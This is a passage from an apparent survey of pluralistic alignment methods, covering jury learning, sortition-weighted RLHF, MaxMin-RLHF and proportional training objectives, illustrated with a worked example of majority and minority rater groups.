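Bridging across the three political groups left out almost as many people as simple popularity did, possibly because the chosen comments kept pleasing the same members of each group. The guarantee reduced the total scores of the selected comments only slightly. Revel and colleagues also show mathematically that this reduction is typically negligible when opinions fall into a few clusters. However, the test re-ranked old comments instead of running on a live platform, and it relied partly on predicted approvals.

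The guarantee is hard to apply to a chatbot that gives one answer. With k = 1, it covers only a group of all 100 raters, so it doesn't protect N. If the model listed four options, the guarantee would cover any 25 raters who approved of the same option, and N, with 30 members, would be large enough. But if approval of B is unrelated to approval of C within each group, only about 13 raters approve of B and not of C. That is too few to require B once C is on the list, so the model can satisfy the guarantee without mentioning B.

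Justified representation would also have done little for the public constitution in *Collective Constitutional AI*. With 1,002 participants and 95 selected statements, the guarantee covers any 11 people who agree on a statement, but only if none of them approves of any of the 95, and hardly anyone would be in that position. Stronger versions entitle larger groups to more than one statement, which is closer to a proportional share.

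## What does jury learning change?

Jury learning lets a designer decide directly whose judgments count and in what proportion, whereas thresholds and bridging scores apply a formula to whatever ratings come in. The method predicts each rater's judgment separately, then uses a simulated jury to decide. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, and tested it on toxic online comments. Panels of AI models that pool their answers or act as judges are also called juries, as in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), but their members do not represent particular people.

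Gordon and colleagues started from the problem with majority labels described earlier. They cite previous work in which a toxicity classifier scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.73 once the researchers properly accounted for the labels of raters outside the majority.

### Predicting each rater's judgment

The data set contains 107,620 social media comments. Five people rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 raters also reported traits such as their gender, race, age, education and political affiliation. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two raters of the same comment disagree 35.9% of the time.

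Most raters judged only about 20 comments, which is far too few to train a separate model for each person. Gordon and colleagues therefore borrowed from the recommender systems that predict whether a viewer will like a film. Such a system usually knows what other viewers thought of the film, whereas a classifier has to judge comments that nobody has rated yet. The researchers joined a recommender network to a language model so that it could work from the text alone. The network combines three kinds of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the system learns during training:

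- The content embedding represents the comment. It comes from BERTweet, a language model pretrained on English tweets, and similar comments get similar numbers.
- Group embeddings represent the rater's traits. The network learns each one from everybody who shares the trait, which helps when a rater has judged few comments.
- The individual embedding represents how this rater differs from other members of the same groups.

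Some layers of the network multiply these features together, so the effect of a comment about religion, for example, can depend on whether religion matters to the rater. Other layers pick up less explicit patterns, and the network then predicts the rating this person would give the comment. The researchers trained the whole system together for two passes through the data. They then froze the language model, because such models quickly overfit, and trained the rest for eight more passes.

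### Twelve seats and many juries

The designer fills 12 seats, the usual number on an American jury. The designer can define a seat by one trait, by a combination such as Black and female, or by naming an individual rater. The system randomly draws raters who fit the seats, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions.

It then repeats the draw with other raters who fit the same seats (100 times in the main tests) and takes the median of the juries' averages as the verdict. If three juries averaged 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3, the verdict would be 1.1, or toxic. This "median of means" limits the damage from a few badly predicted jurors, but not from errors that affect most of them. The spread of the juries' averages also shows how much the verdict depends on which raters were drawn.

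The jury's makeup can vary with the topic. In one of the paper's examples, six seats stay the same for every comment. The other six go to women if the comment contains the hashtag #metoo and to Black jurors if it contains #blm. This gives more weight to people with a stake in the question, but somebody has to write the rules, and a misogynistic comment without the hashtag would go to the ordinary jury.

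A designer can also ask how different the jury would have to be to reach the opposite verdict. Let p(k) be the number of seats that group k has now, p\*(k) its number on the alternative jury, and s(k) the group's predicted rating. For a comment that the jury found non-toxic, the system looks for whole numbers p\*(k) that minimize

sum over groups of (p(k) − p\*(k))²

while the seats still add up to 12 and the new average rating exceeds 1. Suppose six jurors would rate a comment 0.5 and the other six would rate it 1.3. The average is 0.9. Moving one seat to the stricter group raises it to 0.97, and moving a second raises it to 1.03, so the verdict depends on two seats.

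### How accurate are the simulated jurors?

Gordon and colleagues compared the system with a standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for everybody. The test used 5,000 comments that were not in the training data. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on the scale from 0 to 4:

| Raters | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
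| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |

The standard classifier was least accurate for Black raters, and jury learning removed most of that gap. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81. Group traits alone therefore account for less than a third of the improvement, and the rest required identifying the individual rater.

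Errors also partly cancel out within a jury. For 550 comments that ten people had rated, the jury's predicted average rating was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. An error of 0.27 is still sizable for a comment whose average is close to the cutoff of 1.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports less favorable results for a network of the same design, trained with a newer language model on five data sets. The network was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity data, the same comments that Gordon and colleagues had used. This is possibly because only 40% of raters overlapped between training and testing there, compared with at least 85% in the other data sets. The individual embedding cannot help with a rater who is absent from the training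 data. This limitation matters more for a jury that has to admit new people than for one made up of known raters.

### What did moderators do with the seats?

To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit. Each moderator saw sample comments and filled a 12-seat jury for a hypothetical platform by specifying jurors' gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analyzed 16 of the juries, because two moderators had misunderstood the option "Other".

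On average, 74% of the people who rated a comment in the data set were White. The moderators' juries were about three quarters non-White, 2.9 times the share in the data set. Their share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high as the data set's, but the shares of liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted.

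These juries changed an average of 13.6% of decisions from toxic to non-toxic or the reverse. The changes tended to fall on more divisive comments. Two raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments whose decision changed, and 37.2% of the time on the others.

The 13.6% does not isolate the effect of the seats, because the study compared the juries' verdicts with the standard classifier's, not with those of a jury that had the data set's own composition. Some verdicts may have changed only because jury learning predicts ratings differently. The study also does not show that the new verdicts were better, or that users would accept them. The sample was small, with sixteen moderators who had no real community to answer to. Gordon and colleagues also tested only one task, toxicity detection.

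### Twelve seats for the pool of 70 and 30

In the running example, the jury has to choose among three responses. Let each juror's predicted approval equal the approval rate in their group, and let the response with the highest average win:

| Seats for M | Seats for N | A (care home) | B (taking the parent in) | C (comparing the options) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 90% | 5% | 60% | A |
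| 8 | 4 | 63% | 35% | 60% | A |
| 7 | 5 | 57% | 43% | 60% | C |
| 6 | 6 | 50% | 50% | 60% | C |
| 5 | 7 | 43% | 58% | 60% | C |
| 4 | 8 | 37% | 65% | 60% | B |

A wins when N has up to four seats, C wins when it has five to seven, and B wins when it has eight or more. N makes up 30% of the pool, so a proportional jury gives it about four seats (3.6 before rounding) and reproduces the majority's result, A. As long as the jury averages its members' approval, N gets a different answer only if the designer over-represents it.

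With five seats for N and seven for M, each member of N counts 1.7 times as much as a member of M. With eight seats for N and four for M, the ratio is 4.7. This weighting openly breaks May's anonymity condition, under which the result can't depend on who cast which vote, so the designer needs a reason to favor N. Likely reasons are that N usually loses or has more at stake.

Unlike bridging, jury learning can help N by selecting B. If the designer gave N eight seats on 30 out of 100 similar questions and four on the rest, N would get its own answer 30 times, which is a proportional share achieved by taking turns.

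Resampling also removes a minority's chance of winning through the random draw of jurors. A single jury of 12, drawn at random from the 100 raters, would include at least five members of N about 27% of the time, and C or B would then win. A model that used a new random jury for each conversation would therefore depart from the majority's answer in about a quarter of conversations, whereas the median of many such juries gives A every time.

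The designer can also change how the jury combines its members' scores. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes "jury-pluralistic" tests, which evaluate language models against explicitly modeled ratings from diverse people. A welfare function combines the stakeholders' scores, and it need not be the average, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Under the geometric mean, a jury with eight seats for M and four for N gives A only 43%, so C wins with 60%. C would still win if N had only three seats. The choice of formula can therefore protect a minority on a proportional jury, but the designer chooses the formula just as they choose the seats.

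### Who chooses the jury?

The most obvious objection is that a designer can pack the jury. Gordon and colleagues accept that a designer could deliberately exclude a relevant group or unknowingly include people with harmful views. They write that racist jurors will produce a racist model. They claim only that the procedure is explicit, and don't claim that its outcomes are fair. They also note that ordinary training has an implicit jury, which in their data was 74% White.

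"Jury Learning" recommends that organizations disclose the composition of their juries and let the public try out others. People could then object to an exclusion, much as parties in an American court can challenge a juror's removal if it was made on impermissible grounds. In the paper's example of a news-sharing site, community members test different juries and agree on one.

Even when the seats are disclosed, a small change to them can alter the verdict without looking suspicious. A jury with eight seats for M and four for N looks fair, and so does one with seven and five, but they give different answers about the elderly parent. A designer who tries several juries can pick a verdict first and justify the seats afterward. Fixing the seats before anyone sees the verdicts would make this harder.

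With a lottery, the designer no longer chooses individual jurors. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used sortition, which is how citizens' assemblies select members at random within demographic quotas. The candidates were the 1,394 people in PRISM with usable preference data. The quotas were based on the American adult population and covered seven traits, including religion, education and age. Among the lotteries that meet these quotas, the algorithm picks the one that gives the least likely candidate the highest chance of being selected.

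The researchers drew one panel of 145 people and tuned a model only on that panel's choices, weighting each member equally. They tuned a second model on everybody's choices, weighting each rater by their chance of being selected. An AI judge then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by the 75 principles of Huang and colleagues' public constitution. The panel's model beat a model tuned on everybody's choices without weights 61.8% of the time, although it had a tenth of the data. The weighted model beat the same unweighted model 52.0% of the time.

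The gap between those two results is puzzling. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting raters by their chance of selection is the same as averaging the training objective over all the panels the lottery could have drawn, so the two models should have improved by similar amounts if representativeness alone explained the gains. Part of the gain may come from the particular 145 people on the panel, since the researchers drew only one, or from repeated training on a small data set. Only 56 of the panel members came from the American part of the study, though the whole panel met the American quotas.

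Even a perfect lottery would not protect N if N is also 30% of the public, because N would get 30% of the seats and A would still win.

### Groups, small samples and privacy

Seats defined by demographic traits may suggest that everyone in a group thinks alike. Gordon and colleagues reply that their system models individuals, and that its interface shows where each juror falls within their group's range. The lower error for individuals than for groups supports this reply. But the designer usually allocates seats by demographic traits, which only weakly predict preferences. If the members of N are spread evenly across ages, genders and religions, a jury balanced on these traits would still give N only about 30% of the seats. To protect N, the designer would have to select jurors by their past ratings.

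Small groups also provide little data. The test set included only 54 raters who were Hispanic, male and conservative, and the network's predictions for such a group can be wrong if they rely too heavily on data from other groups. The interface blocks any group with too few raters to fill repeated juries and prompts the designer to collect more data. In the moderator study, the researchers had to drop about 4% of the requested juror descriptions for this reason. The rule prevents a designer from inferring a group's opinion from two people's ratings, but it also keeps the smallest groups off the jury until someone recruits more raters from those groups.

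Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a way to decide whom to ask next when the budget for feedback is limited. Their method considers how much each possible question is likely to improve the data about a given person, how good that person's data already are, and what priority the application's designer has set. This could direct more questions to raters whom the model predicts badly. The designer's priorities again affect the result, because they influence whom the method asks before there is a jury to inspect.

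Raters also have to disclose the traits that define the seats, some of which are highly private, such as sexual orientation. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover this information, and call the balance between privacy and accountability an open question. They suggest telling raters about the risk and using differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person. Rare combinations of traits identify people most easily, so the risk is greatest for the small minorities that jury learning might help.

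A platform could also blame an unpopular decision on its jury. Gordon and colleagues respond that the organization remains responsible for what its classifier does. The principle is sound, but their method does nothing to enforce it. The raters can hardly be held responsible either, since a model predicts their votes on comments they have never read.

Finally, simulated jurors do not deliberate, so they can't hear an argument and reconsider. Gordon and colleagues say they borrowed only two features of real juries, a group of people who vote and a process for selecting them. Jury learning has no equivalent of the written critiques that increased dissenters' influence in the Habermas Machine experiments. But simulated dissenters also never give in to the majority, as some participants in those experiments may have done.

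### From ratings to preference data

Toxicity ratings score one comment at a time, while RLHF mostly uses comparisons between two responses. Extending jury learning to comparisons requires a reward model for each rater. One approach gives every response K basic scores that are the same for everybody, and gives each rater u a personal set of weights:

r(u, y) = w₁(u) × v₁(y) + … + w\_K(u) × v\_K(y)

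Here v₁(y) might reflect how detailed response y is, although the learned scores need not have an obvious meaning. Each rater's choices then follow the usual Bradley–Terry model, with that rater's own scores. If the weights can be negative, a single basic score can represent two groups that want opposite things. Adding a juror requires estimating only K numbers.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) builds a jury from such reward models. The language model generates varied candidate responses, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. This process selects a response without changing the language model itself.

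To demonstrate the idea, Freedman simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, using assumptions about how much people in each period valued things like authority, purity and equality. Juries of 30 answered questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. On gender equality, each period's jury chose a different response. A jury drawn from all three periods chose the 16th-century favorite under two of the rules and the 20th-century favorite under the other two. Juries from a single period gave the same answer under all four rules in seven of nine cases, but the mixed jury did so in only one of three. The voting rule therefore seems to matter most when the jury is divided. Because the raters were simulated, these results show how the method works but not how real people would fare.

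Freedman's main voting rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first places. Near-duplicates of a response do not affect the result, so three versions of A could not crowd out C as they can under the Borda count. But instant-runoff voting can also be worse for N than the Borda count. In the earlier Borda count example, A has 55 of the 100 first places and wins immediately under instant-runoff voting, whereas the Borda count selects C.

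A jury of this kind can also keep up with changing opinions. Freedman proposes recruiting new raters in every period and retiring jurors after ω periods. If opinion moves by at most δ per period, the average opinion over those periods lies at most

(ω − 1) × δ / 2

from current opinion. (Errors in estimating the jurors' weights and in sampling come on top of this.) In ordinary retraining, a complete reversal of the raters' views may only cancel the previous round of tuning. Replacing the jurors changes the choice among candidates right away, provided that the language model still generates the response that the new jurors want.

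### Can a model predict individual raters' preferences?

A jury's composition matters only if the simulated jurors differ. If the system predicted the pool's average approval for every juror, A would get 66% and C would get 60% no matter how the designer filled the seats. Recent work on real preference data suggests this is a serious risk.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, including Freedman, 2026) splits each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On Community Alignment, removing every personal part changed accuracy on new comparisons by 0.07 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Restricting the analysis to raters with at least 200 comparisons made no difference, and the personal parts gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either. The method did detect strong personal preferences in artificial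 data with known differences between raters, where using a rater's own fitted preferences instead of another rater's improved accuracy by 40 percentage points. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real raters may still have personal preferences that are weaker or take a form the method misses.

They also found that a formatting error had inflated the results of LoRe, an earlier method of the same kind. The software had stored the losing responses with brackets and quotation marks around them, so a model could identify them without learning anyone's preferences. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

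Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found stable differences between raters in PRISM, especially in how much they rewarded longer responses. But the median participant had only six conversations, which is too few to estimate one person's preferences well. Information about the individual improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole pool improved them by 1.11 points.

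People notice only a small benefit from individual tuning. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which. A pooled model was tuned on everybody's PRISM choices, and an individually tuned model also learned from the participant's own. When participants saw one response from each model, they chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time and the pooled model 28.5%. After longer conversations, they rated the individually tuned model 1.46 points higher than the pooled model on a 100-point scale.

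*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gives a more optimistic picture. In its tests, reward models given no information about the user picked the right response 70–75% of the time, and the paper attributes the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences. However, the benchmark defines the right response by criteria derived from each user's stated needs, so it shows that personalization could help when people say what they want, but not that a model could infer this from a few past choices.

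Knowing the individual may have helped so much with toxicity partly because some people are stricter than others. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a fixed correction for each rater made a toxicity model far more accurate for individuals. A strict rater gives lower scores to both responses in a pair, so this kind of difference cancels out in a comparison. The large improvement in predicting toxicity ratings may therefore not carry over to preference data.

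A developer can avoid the problem by tuning directly on the choices of a selected panel, as Sana and colleagues did, because this requires no predictions. Another option is to collect many more comparisons per person on the questions that divide people. The 200 comparisons per rater in Community Alignment were not enough, but they covered all kinds of everyday requests, so disagreement on a few topics could be hard to detect.

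### Can language models stand in for raters?

A cheaper idea is to have a language model simulate the raters. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an early precedent for training with simulated voters. In a study by Koster and colleagues (2022), participants in a small economic game voted on ways to redistribute money. Neural networks learned to imitate the votes, and a training algorithm then searched for a policy that the simulated voters would support. The resulting policy won a majority among new participants. But the networks had learned from real votes in one simple game, and the aim was to please the majority.

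Kirk and colleagues tested a more ambitious version by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, values and stated preferences for AI, and asking it to rank the four models as that person would. Across all participants, its rankings closely matched the models' overall popularity, but they were much less accurate for individuals. After reading a participant's conversations, GPT-4o named their favorite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favorite 68.8% of the time.

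A simulated rater that predicts the overall ranking but not the individual's is of little use for protecting minorities, because a majority vote already provides the overall ranking. GPT-4o also favored whichever model came first, ranking the first of the four models best 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0% of the time, although the order was random. When it held the conversations itself, the simulated people chose much more similar topics than the real participants did. They also avoided some politically sensitive subjects that real people raised, such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o was an older model by 2026, and Kirk and colleagues note that more advanced simulation methods exist.

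Xu and colleagues tried supplementing human ratings with simulated ones for demographic groups that had few real raters. The simulated ratings came from a language model playing people with the relevant traits. They agreed moderately well with human ratings, and the best way to mix the two depended on the data set. This could let a designer include groups on a jury that would otherwise have too few raters. But the fewer real raters a group has, the harder it is to check whether the simulated ones represent it.

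## Can training serve the worst-off group or give each group its share?

Thresholds, bridging scores and juries change how raters' judgments turn into a verdict on each response. A developer can also change the training objective. A max-min objective trains the model to maximize the reward of whichever group it currently serves worst. A proportional objective trains it to give each group's favorite answer about in proportion to the group's size. Both still leave everyone with the same model, so some researchers prefer to show each user several answers or train more than one model.

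### How max-min training works

Chakraborty and colleagues followed their impossibility result for a single pooled reward with an algorithm called MaxMin-RLHF. The developer chooses how many groups to look for, and the preference data must record which rater made each choice. The algorithm finds the groups by expectation-maximization, which alternates between sorting the raters and refitting the reward models:

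1. Start with a separate reward model for each group.
2. For each rater, calculate how probable that person's recorded choices are under each reward model, and assign the rater to the group whose model makes them most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the raters now in its group.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

A few choices can be enough to assign a rater to a group. If one model gives each of a rater's ten choices a probability of 70% and another gives each 40%, the ten choices together are about 270 times as probable under the first model.

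The algorithm then trains the policy in steps. At each step, it calculates every group's average reward under the current policy and makes an ordinary reinforcement learning update, with the usual KL penalty, to increase the reward of the group with the lowest average.

If the approval rates in the running example serve as rewards, max-min picks C (comparing the options) over A (the care home) and B (taking the parent in), as the minimum score on Remesh did. If the model could produce only A and B, the best policy under max-min would answer A 53% of the time and B 47%, giving each group 50% approval.

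Unlike the Remesh score, max-min training compares groups' averages over all prompts, so the policy may still recommend the care home here if it favors N on enough other questions. A persistent minority has the most to gain because its average is low, while a group that loses only occasionally may get no help.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on their simulated groups, with GPT-4 again judging how often the tuned model's answers beat the original model's. For the first pair of groups, the win rates were:

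| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, groups of equal size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, first group larger by 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Compared with the 10-to-1 model, max-min raises the second group's score by 15 points without lowering the first group's score. But the max-min reward models seem to have come from an even mix of raters, so the middle row is the fairer comparison, and there the gain is eight points. In the other two pairs of groups it is only two to three points, and in tests this small, such differences could easily be due to chance. The GPT-2 test gave a clearer result, because max-min produced film reviews that were both positive and short, which pooled training had failed to do.

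The sorting step put every simulated rater in the right group after four rounds. GPT-4 simulated each rater by following one of two opposed written preferences, which makes the groups easy to separate. Real raters would probably be harder to sort, given how little Eldagla and colleagues gained from modeling personal preferences in Community Alignment.

### Which group is worst off?

To find the worst-off group, a developer must compare rewards across groups, and preference data don't show how to do this. Adding ten to every score in N's reward model would not change how well it fits N's choices, but it would make N look far better off than M, and the updates would then favor M. So the developer must decide what counts as zero for each group.

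One natural choice is to measure each group's gain over the starting policy. If that policy always answers A, switching to C would raise N's approval by 50 points and lower M's by 30, so the smallest gain would be −30 points. Keeping A leaves every gain at zero, so max-min keeps A when applied to gains, although it picks C when applied to approval rates. Measuring gains protects groups that already do well under the starting policy, much as a supermajority rule does.

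### When the worst-off group is also small

The max-min objective does not depend on group size, but group size affects how accurately a developer can estimate each group's reward. MaxMin-RLHF fits each reward model only to its own group's choices, as Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) note in *SharedRep-RLHF*. The possible error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of choices. A group that supplies 1% of a data set of 10,000 comparisons has only 100, so its possible error is about ten times that of a model fitted to the full set. Training may then optimize the policy for a mistaken estimate of what the group wants. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes, max-min came close to treating the groups equally only once the minority made up about 20% of the data.

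Their remedy assumes that the groups share some preferences. As in the personal reward models used for juries, a shared layer learns basic scores from everyone's choices, and each group has its own weights for those scores. The small group's data now have to determine only a handful of weights, and the policy is still trained on the max-min objective.

The table gives the minority's average score, from 0 to 1, in two simulated tasks. In the first, both groups wanted short film reviews and the minority also wanted positive ones. In the second, both wanted correct answers to math problems, but the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted detailed reasoning.

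| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared layer | Math, max-min | Math, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A max-min policy trained on the groups' true scores reached 0.81 on reviews and 0.42 on math, so even the better method fell well short. The shared layer clearly helped the smallest minorities, but on math it did worse than plain max-min when the minority was 15% or larger. Both tasks were also designed so that the groups shared a preference. In the care home case, M's choices could teach the model that N also wants clear and accurate advice, but not that N wants the family to take the parent in.

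A developer can also collect more choices from the small group. Ding and colleagues consider a setting in which an AI model predicts everyone's choices from personal profiles and the developer can afford to replace a fifth of the predictions with real answers. The value of asking a person one more question is roughly

expected reduction in error × priority set by the developer × (current accuracy + ε)^(ρ − 1)

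When ρ is below 1, the last factor is larger for people whose preferences the data represent badly. The constant ε is positive and fixed.

In simulations with synthetic preferences, doubling the priority of a randomly chosen tenth of people at ρ = 1 gave them over a third of the questions. This raised the accuracy of their data by nine to ten points but lowered the average across everyone. At ρ = −5, the chosen group gained only about four points, but the overall average fell by no more than 0.2 points. These priorities had little effect on the finished policy. Across four settings, no measure of how well it predicted people's preferences changed by more than 0.13 points. Asking a group more questions improves the data about that group, but these results give little reason to expect a noticeably different model.

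In pooled training, asking a group more questions also gives it more weight, because each answer counts as a vote. If every member of N judged twice as many pairs as every member of M, A's share of the records would fall from 70% to 54%. With a separate reward model for each group, the extra answers would only make the estimate of N's preferences more accurate.

### Can a tiny or extreme group steer the model?

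Max-min ignores group size, so a very small group can in principle determine the result for everyone. Suppose one of the 100 raters forms a third group and approves of C only 5% of the time. A fourth response, D, tells the family to refuse all professional help. This rater approves of D 30% of the time, and M and N approve of it 20% of the time. Max-min now selects D over C, because D's lowest approval is 20% and C's is 5%. That choice lowers approval by 40 points for each of the other 99 raters and raises it by 25 points for this one.

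Someone who believes the worst off should always come first can accept this. Most people would probably want a less absolute priority, such as the geometric mean over all raters from the earlier discussion of welfare functions. It scores C at 0.59 and D at 0.20, so a single rater cannot impose D. With only M and N in the pool, it still ranks C above A. But if N made up five of the 100 raters instead of 30, A would beat C by 0.81 to 0.60. Any formula that takes account of how many raters a group has will stop protecting a minority once it is small enough.

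The number of groups the developer looks for has a similar effect. If the developer asks for two, the algorithm puts the lone rater into one of the larger groups, where that person's choices hardly affect the reward model. This prevents one person from dominating training, but it also removes any protection for very small minorities.

A developer can instead exclude some responses before comparing the groups' rewards. If D would endanger the parent, the limit on views that harm others rules it out, however many people hold such views. This is a better reply than a minimum group size because it addresses the harm D would do. It does not help when a small group wants something harmless that nearly everyone else dislikes.

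### Giving each answer its share

Proportional methods avoid this problem, because a group of one in 100 can claim only 1% of the answers. The simplest starts from the tuning formula. Xiao and colleagues, who described preference collapse, proposed replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the policy maximizes the average of

r(y) − log(π(y))

At the optimum, π(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)), regardless of the starting policy. A's lead of 0.85 therefore gives A 70% of the answers and B 30%, even if the original model strongly favored one of them. Without an anchor, the policy could also spread its probability over meaningless text, so Xiao and colleagues added a version that applies the rule only to natural-sounding responses.

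This method, called preference matching, reproduces the reward model's preferences, which can differ from the raters'. Suppose every member of M ranks the responses A, C, B and every member of N ranks them B, C, A. The reward model that best fits their pooled rankings scores A 0.58 above C and C 0.58 above B. The matched policy gives A 53% of the time, C 30% and B 17%, so C, which nobody ranks first, appears almost twice as often as B, N's favorite.

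*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with an ensemble, a weighted set of reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the functions that rank the first higher have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. In the example, an ensemble is perfectly calibrated if it gives weight 0.7 to a function that ranks like M and 0.3 to one that ranks like N. The developer trains a policy for each function and draws one of them at random, according to the weights, for each conversation. Users then get A 70% of the time and B 30%.

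The method does not require a record of who made which choice, but it needs several raters per pair to estimate how they split. The first reward model is trained on these vote shares. Each later one is trained on the errors that remain, and after each addition the developer adjusts all the weights. Halpern and colleagues measure the average squared gap between the ensemble's weights and the raters' vote shares. They prove that the number of reward models needed to reduce this gap to ε grows only as 1/ε, however many raters there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general.

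On four data sets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an ensemble of two to four reward models was enough to beat the best possible single reward function on new prompts. The comparison favors the ensemble because it requires the single function to pick one response from every pair, whereas a Bradley–Terry model can predict a 70–30 split in preferences.

The paper also partly addresses the worry about extreme groups. A developer can remove any function that disagrees with raters more than β times as often as the best single function does, plus a margin for calibration error, and the paper bounds how much this can reduce calibration. But a function can look extreme just because few people share its preferences. Where M and N differ, N's function disagrees with 70% of raters and M's with 30%, a ratio of 2.3. At β = 2, the lowest value the theorem allows, the rule would remove N's function,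 and the model would always answer A. At β = 3, the rule would keep N's function but remove that of a similar group making up 20% of raters.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that different populations of raters can produce the same pairwise comparisons. With the rankings above, 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer A to C and 70% prefer C to B. The same figures would arise if 40% ranked the responses A, C, B, 30% ranked them C, A, B, and 30% ranked them B, A, C. The comparisons therefore cannot reveal whether 30% of raters put C first, as in this second population, or nobody does, as in the original. Pairwise calibration cannot distinguish the two populations either.

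Their solution is to calculate a ceiling for each response. Let u(y) be the smallest share of raters who prefer y to any one alternative. The people who rank y first prefer it to every alternative, so they cannot make up more than u(y) of the pool. The policy then gives each response a probability of

u(y) / (sum of u over all responses)

With only A and B, the rule gives them 70% and 30%. With C included, the ceilings are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, which sum to 1.3, so A gets 54% and B and C get 23% each. Whichever population produced the data, every response gets at least 1/1.3, or 77%, of the share that its first-place supporters warrant. Kim and colleagues also prove that with m responses, no method based on comparisons can guarantee more than 2/m of that share for every possible population. With 20 responses, that limit is 10%.

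The rule gives raters a reason to rank a compromise lower than they truly would. If all members of N falsely rank C last, C's ceiling falls to zero and B rises from 23% to 30%. In this example, though, N cannot push B above its true share of 30%, and in the worst case a group of that size could not get more than 65% for its favorite by misreporting.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, the film that received the least relative to its first-place support still got 49% of its proportional share, whereas RLHF without a penalty and Nash learning both left some films with nothing. The rule's recommendations were less popular, however. People preferred them to a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% and 77% for the other two methods. When the researchers tuned a small language model on simulated preferences about style, the lowest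 proportion was 50% with the rule and 38% with DPO. For preferences about level of expertise, the difference was only 14% versus 13%.

### Has a member of N who draws A been served?

A proportional policy gives the same odds to everybody, whichever group the user belongs to. The table compares it with the alternatives when members of both groups ask about the elderly parent:

| Policy | Approval in M | Approval in N | Approval in the whole pool |
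|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| A 70% of the time, B 30% | 64.5% | 35.5% | 55.8% |
| Always C | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A for members of M, B for members of N | 90% | 95% | 91.5% |

A member of N who draws A gets the majority's answer and isn't helped by another user getting B. Members of M also lose, since they draw B 30% of the time. Altogether, 42% of users get the other group's favorite, compared with 30% if the model always answers A.

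Someone who asks many such questions benefits, because about 30 answers in 100 will follow N's view. This is close to the turn-taking Guinier recommends. But a family usually makes this decision only once, and it could get opposite advice by asking the same question again. Random draws are therefore better suited to stories, jokes and images, where variety is welcome. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer, or even a refusal, is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues.

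Proportional answers keep a minority view in circulation, so some members of M will hear the case for taking a parent in. Mill would have valued this, but he wanted people to compare opinions, and a user who sees only one randomly chosen recommendation cannot do that.

### Several answers, or one answer with several views

A model can remove some of the luck by showing each user more than one response. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) studies a model that offers k responses and lets the user choose. It measures how often a random user finds at least one of them as good as the response from any rival model that gives only one. The best possible guarantee is k/(k + 1), which is 50% with one response, 67% with two and 75% with three.

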